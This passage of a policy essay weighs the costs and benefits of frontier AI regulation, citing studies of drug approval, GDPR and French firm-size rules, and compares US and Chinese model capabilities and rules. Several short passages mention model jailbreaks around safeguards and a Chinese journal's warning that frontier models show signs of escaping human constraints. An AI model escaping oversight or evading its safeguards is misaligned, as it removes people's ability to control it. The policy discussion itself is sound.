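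In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering a defined area of work. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), these assessors will publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

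Embedding assessors in a company improves on testing a finished model from outside, because they can read internal messages and ask engineers what went wrong. The companies invited the assessors, though, and wrote the terms with them. Anthropic compares its METR team to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners have a legal right to be there, and the government can order a bank to change its behavior.

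Even bank examiners can get too close to the people they supervise. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim what had gone wrong. His 2009 report found that the New York Fed's staff had been too deferential to the banks. A law could reduce this danger for AI by giving assessors a right of access, rotating them between companies, and letting someone other than the company decide disputes over redactions.

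### What each rule asks officials to know

| Kind of rule | What officials must know | How much the objection damages it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Whether a company published what the law requires | Very little |
| Incident reporting | Which reports are urgent and whom to warn | Little |
| External auditors | Who is competent and independent | Somewhat |
| Government testing | How to find dangerous abilities | Seriously in the US today, much less in Britain |
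| License based on a few set tests | Which results are too dangerous | Seriously, until the tests are reliable |
| License based on general safety | Whether a model is safe in every use | Defeats it |
| Detailed technical mandate | Which safeguards work now and will work later | Defeats it in most cases |
| Ban or pause | Where to draw the line and when to lift it | Somewhat |

The objection that governments know too little is strongest against an agency that tries to certify models as safe in general or tells engineers how to build them, because nobody, including the developers, knows enough to do that. It is much weaker against licensing based on tests for a few specific dangers, although those tests would have to improve first. It hardly applies to disclosure and incident reporting rules, which exist to give governments the knowledge they lack.

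The argument that governments know too little also applies to powers they already have. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June, it gave no public reason. Officials later described the problem as a narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. In the letter published by Sen. Mark Warner's office, the senators asked how the administration would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger, and what chance a company would have to present its own technical evidence. The department acted a few weeks before its small testing center lost its second director of the year. Voting down a new law would leave the department free to do the same thing again.

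## What does regulation cost in lost innovation?

Even a rule that officials understand perfectly can cost more than it is worth. The earlier calculation used an invented figure of $10 billion for compliance work and lost products. Economists have estimated the real cost of rules on drugs, employment and personal data, but they have hardly begun to do the same for AI.

### How rules slow innovation, and how they can help

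The most visible cost is compliance. Companies pay lawyers, auditors and engineers to satisfy a rule, and those people could have been improving products. A product that waits a year for approval helps nobody during that year. Uncertainty can do as much harm as the rule itself, because investors avoid companies when they can't predict their legal position. New laws can create this uncertainty, and so can existing powers, as the Commerce Department's sudden order to Anthropic did in June 2026. Some founders never start a company, and this loss is the hardest to count. Others move abroad, which O'Sullivan and Thierer call "global innovation arbitrage" in their Communications of the ACM essay.

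Rules can also help innovation by protecting public trust. In 1999 an 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, and many investors stayed away from the field for years. A rule that prevents such an accident may save more research than it delays. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 because its safeguards had failed, so weak precautions can slow AI development too. Clear liability also helps, since a hospital is more likely to buy an AI system if it knows who will pay when the system makes a mistake.

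The boldest claim of this kind is the Porter hypothesis. Harvard business professor Michael Porter argued in the 1990s that strict but flexible environmental rules push companies to find better methods, and that the savings can exceed the cost of compliance. The evidence supports a weaker version. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found in 1997 that when American industries had to spend 1% more on pollution control, their research spending later rose by about 0.15%, but they obtained no more patents. Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre found in 2016 that Europe's carbon market had raised low-carbon patenting by as much as 10% among the companies it covered. Rules can direct research toward the problem they address, but there is much less evidence that companies usually end up richer.

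Abiri (2025) goes further in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, writing that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD". Tesla earned a lot by selling the credits it received under California's clean car rules, but both companies also had generous subsidies. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) use the example of aviation in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*. The chance of a fatal accident on a North American flight fell from 1 in 25,000 departures in 1959 to about 1 in 29 million recently, while the industry grew enormously. Some of that improvement came from better engines, radar and flight simulators, so the example shows that strict regulation and rapid growth are compatible, not that one caused the other.

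### New drugs after 1962

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published the classic study of lost innovation, which examined a 1962 law requiring proof that new drugs worked. He used the size of the drug market before the law to estimate that, without it, companies would have introduced about 41 new drugs a year for the rest of the decade. They introduced 16 a year. Peltzman found no improvement in the average quality of new drugs to make up for the difference. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on their prescription spending.

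His method attributes the whole shortfall to the law. But the number of new drugs had been falling since 1959, and the thalidomide disaster made companies and doctors everywhere more cautious. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas accounted for this by comparing the United States with Britain, which had tightened its rules much less. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. The British decline suggests that much of the American decline would have happened without the law, though the law still appears to have roughly doubled the cost of finding a new drug.

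The loss also depends on whether the drugs that disappeared would have worked. When the FDA reviewed the products it had approved before 1962, it found 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective. If many of the missing drugs would also have been ineffective, counting new drugs overstates the loss.

Later studies have looked at delays in approval. In 1992 manufacturers began paying fees that sped up the FDA's reviews, and economists used the change to estimate the value of faster approval. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that it had saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that patients had lost at most 56,000 to unsafe drugs. But the same year Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs the agency had approved just before its new deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later. Both results can be true, because the FDA had been too slow, but hiring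 more reviewers was a safer remedy than rushing the ones it had.

### French firms with 49 employees

A French company that hires its fiftieth worker must, among other duties, set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee, and appoint a union representative. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, used this threshold to study how regulation affects innovation. Their data cover 182,347 French firms between 1994 and 2007, all of which started with 10 to 100 workers.

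Larger firms are generally more likely to patent, but the share of firms with a patent drops sharply just below 50 employees. To check that the law was responsible, the economists looked at how patenting changed when foreign demand for a firm's exports suddenly grew. A 10% larger market normally led to about 1.1% more patents. Firms with 45 to 49 workers responded much less, apparently because they didn't want to grow past the threshold.

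Aghion and colleagues then used a model of the whole economy to estimate the total damage. They estimated that the rules acted like a 2.6% tax on profits and cut innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. That estimate is less certain than the finding about firms near the threshold, because it extends the result to firms far larger than those in the data. They also found that the law deterred only minor improvements and that radical patents did not fall. A firm that was going to cross the threshold anyway had reason to pursue an ambitious invention that would make crossing worthwhile.

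### Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union began enforcing in May 2018, limits what organizations may do with personal data. It is the closest well-studied precedent for AI rules because it is recent and applies to software. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reports the most alarming result. The study followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by 47.2%. Nobody can reliably predict which apps will succeed, so the missing apps included future hits as well as failures. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total. The paper's model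 implied that users would eventually lose about a third of the value they got from apps.

The study mainly compares apps before and after the GDPR, because the law reached app developers worldwide and left no obvious comparison group. In *Response*, a critique from the University of Oxford, Kollnig and Binns (2022) objected that Google was removing low-quality apps from its store at the same time. According to a column in The Irish Times, Google's rejections of new apps rose by 55% in 2018 for reasons unrelated to the GDPR.

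This objection seriously weakens the figure for apps that disappeared. It weakens the figure for new apps less, because entry also fell by half in Apple's store, which Google doesn't control. But Apple had begun its own campaign against clones and template apps in 2017, which may explain part of that fall. The best evidence that the law had some effect may be Janßen and colleagues' survey of 650 German developers, in which one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

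Studies of investment have a better comparison group. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared European technology ventures with American ones. After the law took effect, European ventures received about 26% fewer deals than they would have if they had followed the American trend, and the drop was largest for new companies and those that relied on data. This may overstate the loss, because an investor who moves money from Europe to the United States both lowers the European figure and raises the American one.

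Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that most of the clear decline came from American investors, who led about 21% fewer European deals. Deals by European investors fell by 13%, but that could have been chance. In a revised version, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) also compared industries that depend heavily on data with industries that don't, which makes an unrelated European problem a less likely explanation. Funding rounds with American but no European investors still fell by 19.2% in the data-dependent industries. According to NBER's summary of the research, *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*, Europe lost about $1.6 billion of American investment a year, though the effect weakened over time.

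Many studies found that small companies bore more of the burden, according to Johnson's (2023) literature review, *Economic research on privacy regulation*. He cites a forecast that the world's 500 largest companies would spend $7.8 billion on compliance, or about $16 million each, which is trivial for companies that large. In another survey, 74% of small and medium-sized organizations had spent more than $100,000, a significant expense for organizations of their size. Websites also used fewer outside technology suppliers and tended to keep the biggest, so the supplier market became more concentrated. The number they used returned to its old level within months, partly because regulators did little at first to enforce the law against that industry.

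The evidence on innovation itself is more mixed. In a German survey that Johnson describes, 35% of firms said data protection law hampered their innovation and under 5% said it helped. Yet the number of companies selling privacy technology grew almost eightfold between 2017 and 2023, as Porter would have expected. Martin and von Grafenstein, in *Innovation and the GDPR*, concluded that economists have studied the question surprisingly little and that some widely discussed papers have significant flaws. The estimate that a third of all apps were lost is one of the weakest in the literature.

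These studies all measure the law's costs but not the value of the privacy it was meant to protect. In one survey, also in Johnson's review, Polish students valued the new rights at €6.50 per person per month. If everyone in the EU agreed with them, the rights would be worth about €35 billion a year, far more than the lost American investment. That figure deserves little trust, but leaving out the benefit amounts to valuing it at zero.

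### Why reactors became expensive

Opponents of AI licensing often point to nuclear power. Reactors that American utilities ordered in the late 1960s and early 1970s cost several times as much as earlier ones, and orders then stopped almost completely.

Regulators repeatedly changed safety requirements for reactors under construction, especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Builders had to tear out finished work, and the delays added years of interest when rates were very high. But in a 2020 study, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that over half of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors such as the supervision of workers. Plants that repeated an existing design also cost more than the first of their kind, although experience should have made them cheaper. Safety rules caused part of these increases, since more inspection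 requires more supervisors, but it's difficult to say how much.

Comparing countries provides a rough test. A 2016 study by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found that reactor construction costs had risen much less in France than in the United States and had fallen in South Korea. Both countries licensed their reactors, and each had one main builder that repeated a few standard designs. Critics replied that the study left out interest, which accounts for most of the cost of delay, and that outsiders could not audit the Korean figures. South Korea also discovered in 2012 that suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts.

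The American experience supports the conclusion that changing the requirements halfway through a large project is extremely expensive, but not that any licensing system will destroy an industry. A frontier model developer that learned of a new requirement after spending a billion dollars on training would be in the same position as those utilities.

### What do AI rules cost?

The European Commission published its main cost estimate with the first draft of the AI Act in 2021. For a high-risk system that cost €170,000 to develop, it expected the new requirements to add €6,000 to €7,000 and compliance checks to add another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5 to 9% of the €170,000. It also expected customers to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

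The same study also included a much larger cost for companies without a quality management system, which is a documented process for controlling how a company designs and tests its products. Setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it would cost about €71,000 a year. Large manufacturers already have such systems, but a start-up with a single product might spend more on the system than on the product.

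The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology rules, used the same study to predict that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Researchers who had worked on the original study objected that the think tank had applied the costs far too widely and ignored precautions companies would take without a law. The researchers expected only 5 to 15% of AI systems to count as high-risk. Their objection is sound, but the official estimate counts too little, because it barely accounts for delay or for products that companies would abandon. Both estimates predate the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

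There is less evidence about what California's SB 53 costs developers, because the fiscal analysis of a California bill covers costs to the state, not to the companies that must obey it. The extra cost is probably small, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before the law required them. Anthropic endorsed the bill. The penalties are also small, at no more than $1 million per violation. Johnson points out that obeying the GDPR strictly may cost some companies more than the maximum fine, which gives them a reason to pay the fine instead. A frontier developer could likewise choose to pay SB 53's fine rather than meet a duty that seriously slowed a release.

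Europe has already moved to delay its AI law's duties for high-risk uses, which were due to begin in August 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, then proposed a delay that November. It said that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late and that many countries had not yet appointed enforcement authorities. It also wanted to reduce costs for business. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The delay doesn't cover the duties for general-purpose models.

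The missing standards were a good reason for delay. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*, argue that the GDPR became workable partly because companies could follow an existing international standard for information security, which turned vague legal duties into a series of steps. They warn that AI is harder to standardize because a model's behavior can change with its setting in ways no one tested. When a company must obey a law without knowing what counts as compliance, it bears the full burden of uncertainty and the public gets little extra safety.

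### Releases and investment

Some AI products have reached the EU late. Google released its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and in the EU that July. Meta said in 2024 that it would withhold some of its Llama models from the EU because the regulatory environment was "unpredictable". Its AI assistant arrived there in March 2025, well after its American release. Apple postponed several AI features for iPhones in the EU. But these companies were mostly worried about the GDPR and a competition law, the Digital Markets Act, rather than the AI Act. They also had an interest in making the rules look harmful.

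Italy's privacy regulator forced OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for about four weeks in the spring of 2023, which allowed economists to measure the effect of losing a model altogether. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe, and first reported that Italian output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. With a larger sample, they later found that experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, while inexperienced ones briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT. The models of 2023 were far weaker than today's, so a similar ban would probably do more damage now.

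SB 53 has had no obvious effect on model releases so far. In its first year, developers released several generations of more capable models, and Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview voluntarily. This is weak evidence, since nobody knows what developers would have released without the law. Europe has also kept attracting some AI investment. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a year after the AI Act became law, although one deal doesn't show how many others fell through.

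### Is Europe behind because of its rules?

Both sides use Europe's weakness in technology as evidence. In a 2024 article, "The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation", the law professor Anu Bradford attributes this weakness less to strict digital rules than to a market still divided by language and national law, a shortage of investors willing to take risks, harsh treatment of bankrupt entrepreneurs, and failure to attract skilled immigrants. Google, Amazon and Facebook were dominant long before the GDPR existed, which supports her argument.

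Figures that Jia and colleagues cite also fit her account. Over the past decade, annual venture capital investment averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States. Since 2013, American investors have raised 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion, and Europeans have raised 11.

In his 2024 report on competitiveness for the Commission, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, accepted most of Bradford's list but added regulation to it. Silicon Continent quotes his count of "around 100 tech-focused laws" and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He also found that about 30% of the European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. In September 2025 he called for a pause in the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

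Bradford and Draghi disagree less than the people who quote them do. Bradford argues persuasively that repealing the GDPR would not give Europe a company like Google. But bankruptcy law and language barriers didn't suddenly change in May 2018, when the GDPR took effect, so they can't explain why American investors pulled back from data-dependent European ventures at that time. Draghi's count of laws doesn't show which of them do harm. Some of Europe's burden comes from 27 countries applying the same law differently, and a single rule would reduce it. Cruz makes a similar complaint about state AI laws in the United States, which supports having one good federal law at least as much as having none.

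### A start-up and a frontier developer

Suppose a disclosure and reporting law costs each developer it covers $2 million a year, enough to pay for a few specialists and some legal advice. The table shows that cost as a share of three imaginary developers' spending, first if the law covers every developer and then if it covers only those with revenue above $500 million.

| Developer | Yearly spending | Yearly revenue | Share if the law covers everyone | Share with the revenue threshold |
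|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | $10 billion | $8 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Mid-sized developer | $400 million | $200 million | 0.5% | 0 |
| Start-up | $5 million | $1 million | 40% | 0 |

A real start-up would have less to report and would spend less than $2 million, but a fixed cost that the largest developer would hardly notice could still ruin a small one. The threshold removes this problem with almost no loss of safety, provided that the dangerous models all come from large companies.

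A threshold based on computing power can cover a new company that has raised a lot of money but has no revenue. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip in 2023, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so reaching SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at $2 an hour. Any company that crosses the threshold can therefore afford $2 million, about 1.4% of the cost of that training run.

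This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. If the price halves every two years, the same training run will cost about $17 million after six years, and complying with the law will cost more than a tenth of that. A legislature that wants to spare small companies will have to raise the threshold, but models don't necessarily become safer when they become cheaper to train.

Thresholds can also discourage growth, as the French firms with 49 employees show. A duty that costs $2 million shouldn't discourage much, since few companies would turn down revenue above $500 million to save 0.4% of it. But if crossing the threshold meant a $50 million licensing process, a company might keep its revenue just below the limit, or train a model with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations.

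Delay would cost the frontier developer far more than paperwork. Suppose a new model would add $2 billion a year to its revenue. A delay of 45 days, the review period in Warner's bill, would cost it about $250 million, more than 100 times the yearly cost of the reporting law. The delay would be shorter if the developer did its own final testing during the review. Testing rules should be judged mainly by how many days they add.

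### How far these results carry over

The GDPR applies to almost every organization that handles personal data, from Google to a village dentist, and it restricts how they use that data, which many of them need to do to make money. A frontier safety law applies to a handful of very rich companies and puts few restrictions on their products. The studies of the GDPR's effects on apps and venture deals are therefore a poor guide to how SB 53 will affect innovation. They are much more useful for predicting the effects of the AI Act's high-risk duties, which apply to many small companies, or of any American law that covered every business using AI.

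A safety law could still affect start-ups indirectly. Many of them build products on another company's frontier model, so their products would be delayed if that model were delayed or withdrawn. But a law that requires developers to test their models and publish the results could also save start-ups money, because a model's thousands of customers could rely on those results instead of each paying for its own tests.

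The French study is useful mainly as a warning about where to set a threshold. Its estimate of 5.7% less innovation is for permanent employment duties on ordinary firms, and there is no reason to expect the same figure for AI developers.

The drug studies are the most worrying for supporters of strict rules. Drug law requires an agency's approval before sale, as AI licensing would, and even the more careful estimates suggest that this made new drugs much more expensive to find. Licensing could raise the cost of developing AI in the same way, and it would start without an equivalent of the clinical trials that give drug regulators a fairly clear basis for approving drugs. But a bad drug harms the people who take it, while the disasters AI licensing is meant to prevent could harm everyone, so the same delay might prevent more harm.

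Better evidence on frontier AI will be hard to get. Economists studied the GDPR's effects by comparing thousands of ventures on two continents, but there are only a few frontier developers, and all the leading American ones do business in California. There is no similar group of developers outside the law to compare them with, so even a large effect might not show up in the data.

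## Would rules at home hand the lead to China?

The cost of a safety law matters more if a rival doesn't have to pay it. Some people oppose a law even when they accept that it would cost little, because they think China would gain from even a small American delay.

### What Vance, Cruz and the companies argued

Vice President J.D. Vance gave the best-known version of the argument at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for spying, propaganda and war.

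A few weeks earlier the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model about as good as OpenAI's o1. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then Trump's AI adviser, wrote that Trump had been right to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. He said the order had held back American companies "without asking whether China would do the same", which he thought it obviously would not. When Ted Cruz announced a Senate hearing that May, he said America should "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

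Companies made the same case when the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in March 2025. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government in place of burdensome state laws. Google also wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but also wanted federal agencies to get better at testing powerful models. Abiri, who collected these statements, notes that Chinese officials talk similarly. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies.

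Stated in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. Rules at home slow AI development by enough to matter.
2. A lead over China lasts, and is large enough to be useful.
3. China will not restrain its own developers.
4. The benefits of leading are greater than the dangers the rules would remove.

Whether the first premise is true depends on the rule. The history of drug approval suggests that licensing could slow AI a good deal, while a reporting law would cost a frontier developer very little relative to its budget. The other three premises depend on facts about China, some of which have changed in the past few months.

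### How far behind are Chinese models?

Every model at the frontier from 2023 through 2025 was American, according to Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a gap ranging from four to 14 months. In April 2026, the US government's testing center at NIST, the federal standards agency, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier (*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*).

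Other measures suggested a small gap. The same month, Stanford's annual AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, used a different measure and found a gap of 9% for May and 6% for June, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%. China Daily is a state newspaper, but its figure is close to Stanford's.

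Percentages like these are hard to interpret. A 3% difference in scores might take a company a month or a year to make up. And if both models answer almost everything on a test correctly, the test can't show much difference between them.

In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and some analysts concluded that China had caught up. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks". K3 beat the best American models at some tasks, such as designing web pages, and cost about a third as much per task as Anthropic's Fable 5.

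Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking. Within days, British and American government testers published a joint assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which included a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). A country can therefore be weeks behind in web design but much further behind in a skill that matters to its army.

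Moonshot narrowed that gap too. Its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that it did about as well on three new simulated networks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June, though neither model completed the hardest network. Judging by release dates, Moonshot is about four months behind in hacking.

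The same model shows how quickly a small gap can grow again. In October, K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the testing company Artificial Analysis's broad index, fourth in the world (*Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) reported in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that, with K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model would be only three points behind the best closed one. By early December the model was 11 to 12 points behind the leaders, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). American companies had released stronger models in the meantime, but the two comparisons may also use different versions of the index.

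Some of the disagreement is about how to measure the gap, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Suppose the best American model scores 150 in January, the next one scores 156 in May, and a Chinese model scores 153 in July. China is then six months behind if we compare its model with the January one, and two months behind if we compare it with the May one. A smooth line through the American scores reaches 153 in March, which makes the gap four months. scaling01 prefers the smooth line, which seems right, because the other methods depend on when companies happen to release models.

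Epoch AI's figures show the same problem. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. But Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate a rise of 8 points would take almost seven months.

| Date | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
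| 2023–2025 | Leading models on Epoch AI's index | 7 months on average |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in US government tests | About 8 months |
| April 2026 | Best models in Stanford's AI Index | 2.7% |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence's measure | 6% |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 in the joint hacking assessment | 32.2% against 76.2% |
| October 2026 | China Daily's figure | About 3% |
| Late 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro in AISI's simulated attacks | About 4 months |
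| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis' index | 11 to 12 points |

Four to eight months is a reasonable range for the American lead in late 2026. All these comparisons use models that companies have released or offered to testers. American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so their true lead could be longer, though nobody outside the Chinese companies knows what those companies haven't released.

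### What a 45-day review would cost

How much the 45-day review in Mark Warner's bill would shorten the lead over China depends on what the company would otherwise have done in that time.

In the worst case, the company finishes all its own testing and then waits 45 days for the government's board, which uses up more than a third of a four-month lead. If the company instead hands over the model when it begins 30 days of final testing, the review adds only 15 days. If that testing takes 45 days or longer, the review adds no delay unless the board finds a problem.

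| Rule | Delay | Share of a four-month lead | Share of an eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review after the company's testing | 45 days | 37% | 18% |
| Review alongside 30 days of testing | 15 days | 12% | 6% |
| Review alongside 45 days of testing | None | 0 | 0 |
| Six-month pause in development | 183 days | 150% | 75% |

The delay also stays at 45 days for every release, because the company can train its next model while the board examines the current one. A rule that slowed research itself by 10% would eventually do more damage, though it would look milder than a 45-day wait when it passed. The country would be 2.4 months behind schedule after two years and nearly five months behind after four.

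A company loses sales and feedback from users while its model is reviewed before release. The country loses less, because the government and the company's researchers could use the model during those 45 days. If Chinese developers learn partly by studying American models, a later release delays them as well. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, gave American defenders a head start over their rivals.

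The six-month pause would erase a four-month lead if China carried on, so the argument from competition is strong against a pause by one country. It is fairly strong against a licensing system that took months to reach each decision. It has almost no force against incident reporting, which doesn't delay releases.

### What China requires of its own developers

Sacks was wrong about regulation in general when he said "Obviously not." China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, two months before Biden signed the order Sacks was criticizing.

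Those rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, apply to services that a company offers to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, as almost any chatbot could, the company must register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration and pass a security assessment before launch. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks for the assessment. The company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. The model must also answer nearly all of a set of harmless questions, so a company can't pass by building a chatbot that refuses everything.

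Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both with a label that people can notice and with a hidden one in the file's metadata. Social media platforms must check for these labels and warn users about content that seems to come from AI.

These duties have delayed products. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to the public until the end of August. Abiri reports that the Chinese press blamed the new rules for the delay, although part of it came from waiting for the government to finish writing them. Approval later became quicker. Regulators cleared more than 40 models in the first six months and had registered 346 services by March 2025. Abiri writes that most leading models won approval within weeks once companies knew what paperwork to submit.

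Scholars disagree about how strict this system is. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whom Abiri cites, calls the 2023 measures "quite heavy-handed". The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang thinks China has been deliberately lenient to give its companies a short-term advantage. There is evidence for both views. The government dropped the first draft's plan to license all such services and its demand that their output be true, but it kept strict rules on content, including a duty to uphold "core socialist values".

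The system is mainly meant to control content. Most of the 31 risks concern political speech, discrimination, unfair business practices, and violations of privacy or copyright. The assessment doesn't require a company to check whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon or would try to escape from a test. The Measures also exempt research and models that companies use only internally, so an accident like OpenAI's in July could happen in Beijing without breaking them. Sacks had a point in this narrower sense, because Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and China had no equivalent.

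China may be moving toward such rules. On November 3, 2026, its economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Those standards would presumably cover training, which the 2023 rules barely address. But the State Council put an AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 and never sent a draft to the legislature, so the announcement is only weak evidence of new rules until the government publishes a text.

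The same month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay matters because party journals help set the terms in which officials discuss a problem, but companies are not required to follow it.

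Chinese companies face more duties before launching a chatbot than American ones do, so the third premise is false if it means that China leaves its developers alone. The premise is still largely true of the dangers that American frontier bills address, because China does not yet require its companies to test for them. But Chinese officials have started to describe those dangers in public, which makes it riskier to assume that China will never require such tests. Whether each country would accept limits if the other did is a separate question.

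### Chips, electricity, people and theft

A safety law probably has only a small effect on America's lead over China. Access to chips may have the largest. Abiri cites an estimate that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China. According to the Stanford report of April 2026, American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion, up from $109 billion in 2024.

Chinese companies got around American limits on chip exports partly by renting Nvidia chips in other countries, and such chips were reportedly crucial to Kimi K3. In November the Commerce Department moved to stop this. Its new rule requires an export license to ship American chips to a foreign data center if the center will give companies from China or other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 H100 chips provide. At the rate assumed earlier for an H100, 750 of them would need more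 than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that trigger California's law. The rule leaves room for ordinary business use but hardly any for training a frontier model, unless a company can spread the work across many data centers.

Z.ai, another leading Chinese developer, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but may now have to wait until 2027 because of the chip rule. Moonshot's interval between major models could grow from six months to a year or more, which would put Kimi K4 in mid-2027. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, stresses that this information comes from insiders, who may be using American policy as an excuse. If the insiders are right, the chip rule will delay Moonshot about four times as long as Warner's review could delay an American company.

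Export controls also regulate in advance, and they cost American companies money. In 2025, Nvidia expected restrictions to cost it $8 billion in sales in one quarter. Politicians who support these controls evidently don't believe that every binding rule on American technology companies helps China.

China has an advantage in electricity. It added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, nearly nine times as much as the United States. Anthropic warned in its 2025 submission that a shortage of power might force American developers to build overseas. This gives opponents of regulation a good argument for faster permits for power plants and transmission lines, but not for weaker safety tests, because weakening those tests would not connect data centers to the grid any sooner.

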